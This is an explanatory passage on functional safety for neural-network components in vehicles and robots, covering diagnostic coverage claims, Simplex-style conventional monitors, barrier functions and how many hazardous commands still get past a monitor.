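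Their figure relies on a statistical test that estimates each trained network's remaining error probability, with an upper confidence limit. To make the test thorough, they first analyse the network mathematically and divide the possible images into classes whose members the network treats alike. The figure also assumes that the redundant channels fail independently, and it is very sensitive to that assumption. Suppose each module misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the modules are independent, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion cases. If just 1 per cent of one module's misses affect all three, they all miss the same obstacle at least once in 100,000 cases.

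Peleska and colleagues avoid the problem of the hardware metrics by claiming no diagnostic coverage. They state a hazard rate for the whole function and assess the learned part under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous products, because the European railway standards do not cover verification of AI-based components. They also limit the result to trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres per hour, because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds. A freight train has an advantage over a car here because stopping is usually safe.

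### A measured 80 per cent or a borrowed 99

One objection is that such demanding requirements are counterproductive. If a claim of 99 per cent coverage takes three million hours of driving and matching the technique to a table row takes an afternoon, teams will look for a matching row, especially because a higher rating can raise the SIL that a design may claim. A strict assessor might even lead a team to leave out a useful monitor that it cannot rate.

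A team can install a monitor without claiming any coverage for it, which answers the last concern. The rest of the objection has some merit, but it assumes that only 99 per cent coverage is worth having. Suppose the hundred test cars collect 50 independent errors in 500,000 hours, which takes two and a half years, and the monitor detects 45 of them. This supports a claim of at least 80 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence. The team should then plan for the monitor to miss up to 8,000 of the fleet's 40,000 hazardous wrong predictions a year, rather than the 400 implied by a borrowed figure of 99 per cent.

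The team can act on the higher number, for example by adding a radar check or limiting the car's speed at dusk, and can examine the five missed errors for a common cause. A lower figure does not affect the hardware calculation, because the two belong in separate parts of the safety case. According to *CUBICS*, complete statistical evidence for a whole system is typically neither available nor required in current industrial practice, and safety cases combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

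If 80 per cent coverage is too low to meet the target for the braking function, the team has to reduce the network's error rate, restrict where the car may use the function, or find a better monitor.

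## Giving the safety function to the monitor

If the measured coverage is too low, the braking team can try to do without a coverage claim for the network. In this design, the network carries no safety requirement, and an independent conventional monitor meets the full SIL or ASIL. The car should then be safe whatever the network outputs, as long as the monitor works. Lundteigen (2026) writes in *Functional Safety* that the current edition of IEC 61508 does not permit the use of AI, so a design that keeps AI out of the safety function is also the easiest to reconcile with the standard.

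*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, 2023) lists several architectures of this kind. The best known is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes a version for neural networks. In this version, a decision block monitors a neural controller and, when it detects an error, switches to a simpler controller that performs less well but engineers can trust more.

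### A network without a safety requirement

Morikawa and Matsubara describe how a monitor could perform the safety function under the functional safety standards. The monitor sits outside the learned component and checks its output or the feedback from the actuator (the brakes, in the car example). When it detects a dangerous situation, it stops the learned component or replaces its output with a safe value the developers chose in advance. Engineers can then treat the learned component as not safety-related, and the monitor takes on the SIL or ASIL the component would have had.

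This works only if the network and the monitor are sufficiently independent. The developers have to look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply, and for cascading failures, in which a failure of one leads to a failure of the other. For example, if the network's program can write to the monitor's memory, a bug in that program could disable the monitor. The developers must remove the causes of any such failures they find.

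Morikawa and Matsubara consider this the most applicable of their five concepts in practice. They score it 7 for cost and difficulty (lower is better), compared with 11 for redundant networks. The extra hardware is expensive, but after the network is retrained, only the integration test has to be repeated.

The coverage ratings can be used as intended for the monitor's own hardware. The monitor has a processor, a memory and perhaps a radar, which all fail at random in ways that the IEC and ISO list. The team can run the monitor's program on two processor cores in lockstep, start from the high rating for this technique and enter in the worksheet the coverage it can justify.

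The safety case must still cover the network. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* summarises the conditions under which IEC 61508 lets developers treat a control system as not safety-related. They must assume that it fails dangerously more than once in 100,000 hours and demonstrate that it achieves the assumed rate. They must also determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and keep it separate from every safety-related system. The team therefore needs an error rate for the network and a list of the ways it can go wrong, both of which are hard to obtain for a pedestrian detector.

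The usage levels in TR 5469 raise a similar difficulty. A component is at level D if it is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one. At that level, ISO and IEC consider existing risk reduction concepts applicable to AI of any class, even class III. Level C is for AI that can affect a safety function indirectly, and ISO and IEC know of no sufficient methods for class III AI at that level. Their example for level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. A network raises that rate if it issues hazardous commands that the monitor has to stop, so it arguably belongs at level C even if it runs on a separate computer.

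### Limits on the output

The monitor can also keep the network's output within a safe range. In the simplest version in TR 5469, a conventional function calculates upper and lower bounds for each input and cuts off any output outside them. Some engineers call this a safety cage.

Fixed bounds usually don't suit systems that respond slowly to a command, such as anything heavy that moves. Suppose a network steers a factory vehicle towards a wall. A speed limit of 2 metres per second does not prevent a collision, because the vehicle can hit the wall at exactly that speed. A better monitor compares the distance to the wall, d, with the distance the vehicle needs to stop:

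h = d − v² / (2b),

where v is the speed and b is the deceleration under full braking. If b is 1 metre per second squared, a vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop. At 5 metres from the wall, h is 3 metres and the monitor accepts the network's commands. When h falls to zero, the monitor applies the brakes fully. From then on, the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the distance to the wall, and the vehicle comes to rest just before touching it.

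Control engineers call h a barrier function. The vehicle starts with h above zero, and the monitor never lets h become negative, whatever the network commands. This guarantee is much stronger than a detection rate from a test, but it depends on the model of the vehicle. On a wet floor that halves the deceleration, the vehicle needs 4 metres to stop and hits the wall. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds adds 0.6 metres. The monitor therefore needs margins for the worst case, and according to TR 5469, the resulting safe regions are typically conservative.

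ISO and IEC warn that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it behaves like the limiter, which negates the benefit of using it. Bensalem and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the monitor raises a warning on every input and the network is safe but performs badly. The braking team would approach this extreme if its monitor slowed the car for every radar reflection near the road, because how well the network recognised pedestrians would then matter little.

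### What still gets through

When the monitor is built to the full SIL, nobody claims any coverage for the network, but safety still depends on the share of hazardous commands that the monitor's rules detect. Suppose a network issues 10 hazardous commands a year, the rules detect 90 per cent of them, and the monitor's hardware fails on 1 demand in 100. The rules miss 1 command a year, which gets through even if the hardware works perfectly. Of the 9 they detect, the hardware fails to stop an average of 0.09 a year. In total, 1.09 hazardous commands a year get through.

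In general, with D hazardous commands a year, a share c that the rules recognise and a probability q that the hardware fails on demand, the number that gets through is

D × [(1 − c) + c × q].

The following table shows what the team gains by improving either part of the monitor:

| Share the rules recognise | Hardware fails on | Missed by the rules per year | Lost to hardware per year | Total per year |
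|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 demand in 100 | 1 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| 90% | 1 demand in 1,000 | 1 | 0.009 | 1.009 |
| 99% | 1 demand in 100 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.199 |
| 100% | 1 demand in 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Making the hardware ten times as reliable reduces the total by only about 7 per cent, whereas better rules can reduce it by up to 91 per cent. Lundteigen explains the usual calculation, in which the rate of hazardous events is the demand rate times the probability that the safety function fails on demand. A team that used only the hardware figure for this probability would expect 0.1 events a year, about an eleventh of the actual number.

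The SIL could be misleading too. IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand for functions that have to act less than once a year, and a failure rate per hour for those that act more often. Suppose a better network issued a hazardous command only once every two years. The monitor's hardware, with a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, would be at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. But the probability that a hazardous command gets through would be 0.109, which is too high even for SIL 1.

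The 10 per cent that the monitor's rules do not recognise previously lowered the coverage figure. It is now a gap in the monitor's specification, and therefore a systematic failure of the monitor. Diagnostics on the monitor's hardware cannot find this gap, because the hardware carries out the incomplete rules correctly.

An assessor could find gaps in the monitor's rules by comparing them with the hazard. IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one intended to achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. If the event is "the car hits a pedestrian", a monitor that recognises only some of the dangerous situations is not a complete safety function. The team could narrow the event to "the car hits an object that the radar measures in its path", for which the rules might be complete, but it would then need another way to protect pedestrians the radar does not detect.

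The network's error rate also matters. If an update raised the number of hazardous commands from 10 to 100 a year and the monitor still recognised 90 per cent, 10.9 a year would get past the monitor. The share it recognises could also change, as it did when Terrosi and colleagues paired one monitor with five versions of a driving network. An integration test after retraining is therefore not enough unless the monitor recognises every hazardous command, whichever network issues it.

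### A speed limit and a missed pedestrian

Whether a monitor can take on the safety function depends on the hazard. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2020) say that designers should ask whether they can find a safe and effective region of operation and describe it in terms that are easier to assure than the network. Designers should also ask whether the monitor can detect when the system leaves this region, and whether a recovery function can then act.

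The answer to all of these questions can be yes for a robot's speed. Suppose a network plans the movements of a robot arm that works next to people, and the risk assessment limits the arm's speed to 0.25 metres per second. Sensors in the joints measure the speed, and the monitor stops the arm if the speed gets too close to the limit. The monitor needs no information about the network's plan or the cause of its error, because every violation appears in the measurement. A force limit works the same way, with force sensors instead of speed sensors.

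The designers still have to allow for delay. If the arm can accelerate at 5 metres per second squared and the monitor needs 30 milliseconds to react, the arm may gain 0.15 metres per second in that time. The monitor must therefore act at 0.10 metres per second to keep the arm below 0.25. This reduces performance somewhat, but the rules can then detect practically all violations of the limit. The remaining failures are mostly in the hardware, where the coverage ratings help. Someone also has to justify the limit itself, since a slow arm with a sharp tool can still injure people.

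*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a similar division of labour for refuelling ships with hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, an AI system forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. An independent conventional shutdown system closes the valves when the measured concentration reaches the lower flammability limit, 4 per cent in air. The shutdown system does not use the forecasts, whose average error of about 1.8 percentage points would be large for a 4 per cent threshold.

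The forecasts and the shutdown may use the same sensors. A sensor that reads too low could therefore both mislead the operators and delay the shutdown, so the sensors have to meet the requirements of the safety function. Flehmig and colleagues place their AI system at usage level D. One could argue for level C, because the forecasts are meant to help operators avoid a shutdown, which would lower the demand rate on the safety function.

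They also point out that a conventional controller may not handle images reliably. The braking team faces this problem. In the pedestrian example, the hazardous command is the ordinary one to continue without braking, which is safe on an empty road but dangerous if a man in a dark coat is crossing. No bound on the command can separate these cases. A barrier function needs the distance to the man, which the monitor can calculate only if it has detected him. The monitor therefore needs the same perception as the network to decide whether the network's output is wrong.

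According to Delseny and colleagues, developers generally use machine learning for functions that no other technique performs as well. Delseny and colleagues still see a role for a conventional monitor where it can ensure safety by itself while the network provides other kinds of performance. The robot arm fits this case well, but the pedestrian detector does not.

Certified Control, a variation of Simplex, might make the monitor's task easier. As Aniculaesei describes it, a certificate provides evidence that the proposed action is safe. The braking team's monitor would then check this evidence instead of searching the image itself. But the evidence for driving on would have to show that nobody is in the way. An empty list of boxes does not show this, so the certificate would need measurements of free space, for example from a laser scanner. The monitor would again stop the car for harmless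 objects unless it could tell them from people.

A conventional monitor can still prevent many accidents. If the monitor in the calculation above recognised 76 per cent of the hazardous commands, matching the best result of the laser monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested, it would miss 2.4 of the 10 each year. That is a useful reduction in risk, but the team could not use it to justify exempting the network from all safety requirements.

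### Moving safety from the model to the monitor

Some practitioners dislike this design. Heyn and colleagues interviewed a developer of sensor and perception functions who said that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead" and that this was wrong. The developer thought the two should provide safety together. A functional safety manager described the extra work needed when parts with and without safety requirements share a system, such as protecting the monitor's memory and communication. Another interviewee said that cars have little computing power to spare, so the monitor has to use very little of it or may even need its own device.

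The researchers interviewed only ten people. Eight worked at five companies, ranging from a firm with just over a hundred employees to multinationals, and two were academics with industry experience. The researchers looked for a variety of roles but depended on contacts at the companies to suggest people. They do not report how many of the ten objected to relying on the monitor alone. The interviews show that the concern exists in industry but not how common it is.

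Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the network and the monitor. The monitor could then be faster, need less computing power and restrict the network less. However, the network would have its own safety requirements, which might lead to requirements for the training data.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests pairing an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor that developers verify to a lower level, such as ASIL B. This monitor would be cheaper than the one in Morikawa and Matsubara's concept, which keeps the original ASIL. ISO 26262 allows developers to divide an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements for sufficiently independent elements, but the network then has to meet ASIL B too. The braking team would therefore need evidence for the network, which this design was supposed to free from safety requirements.
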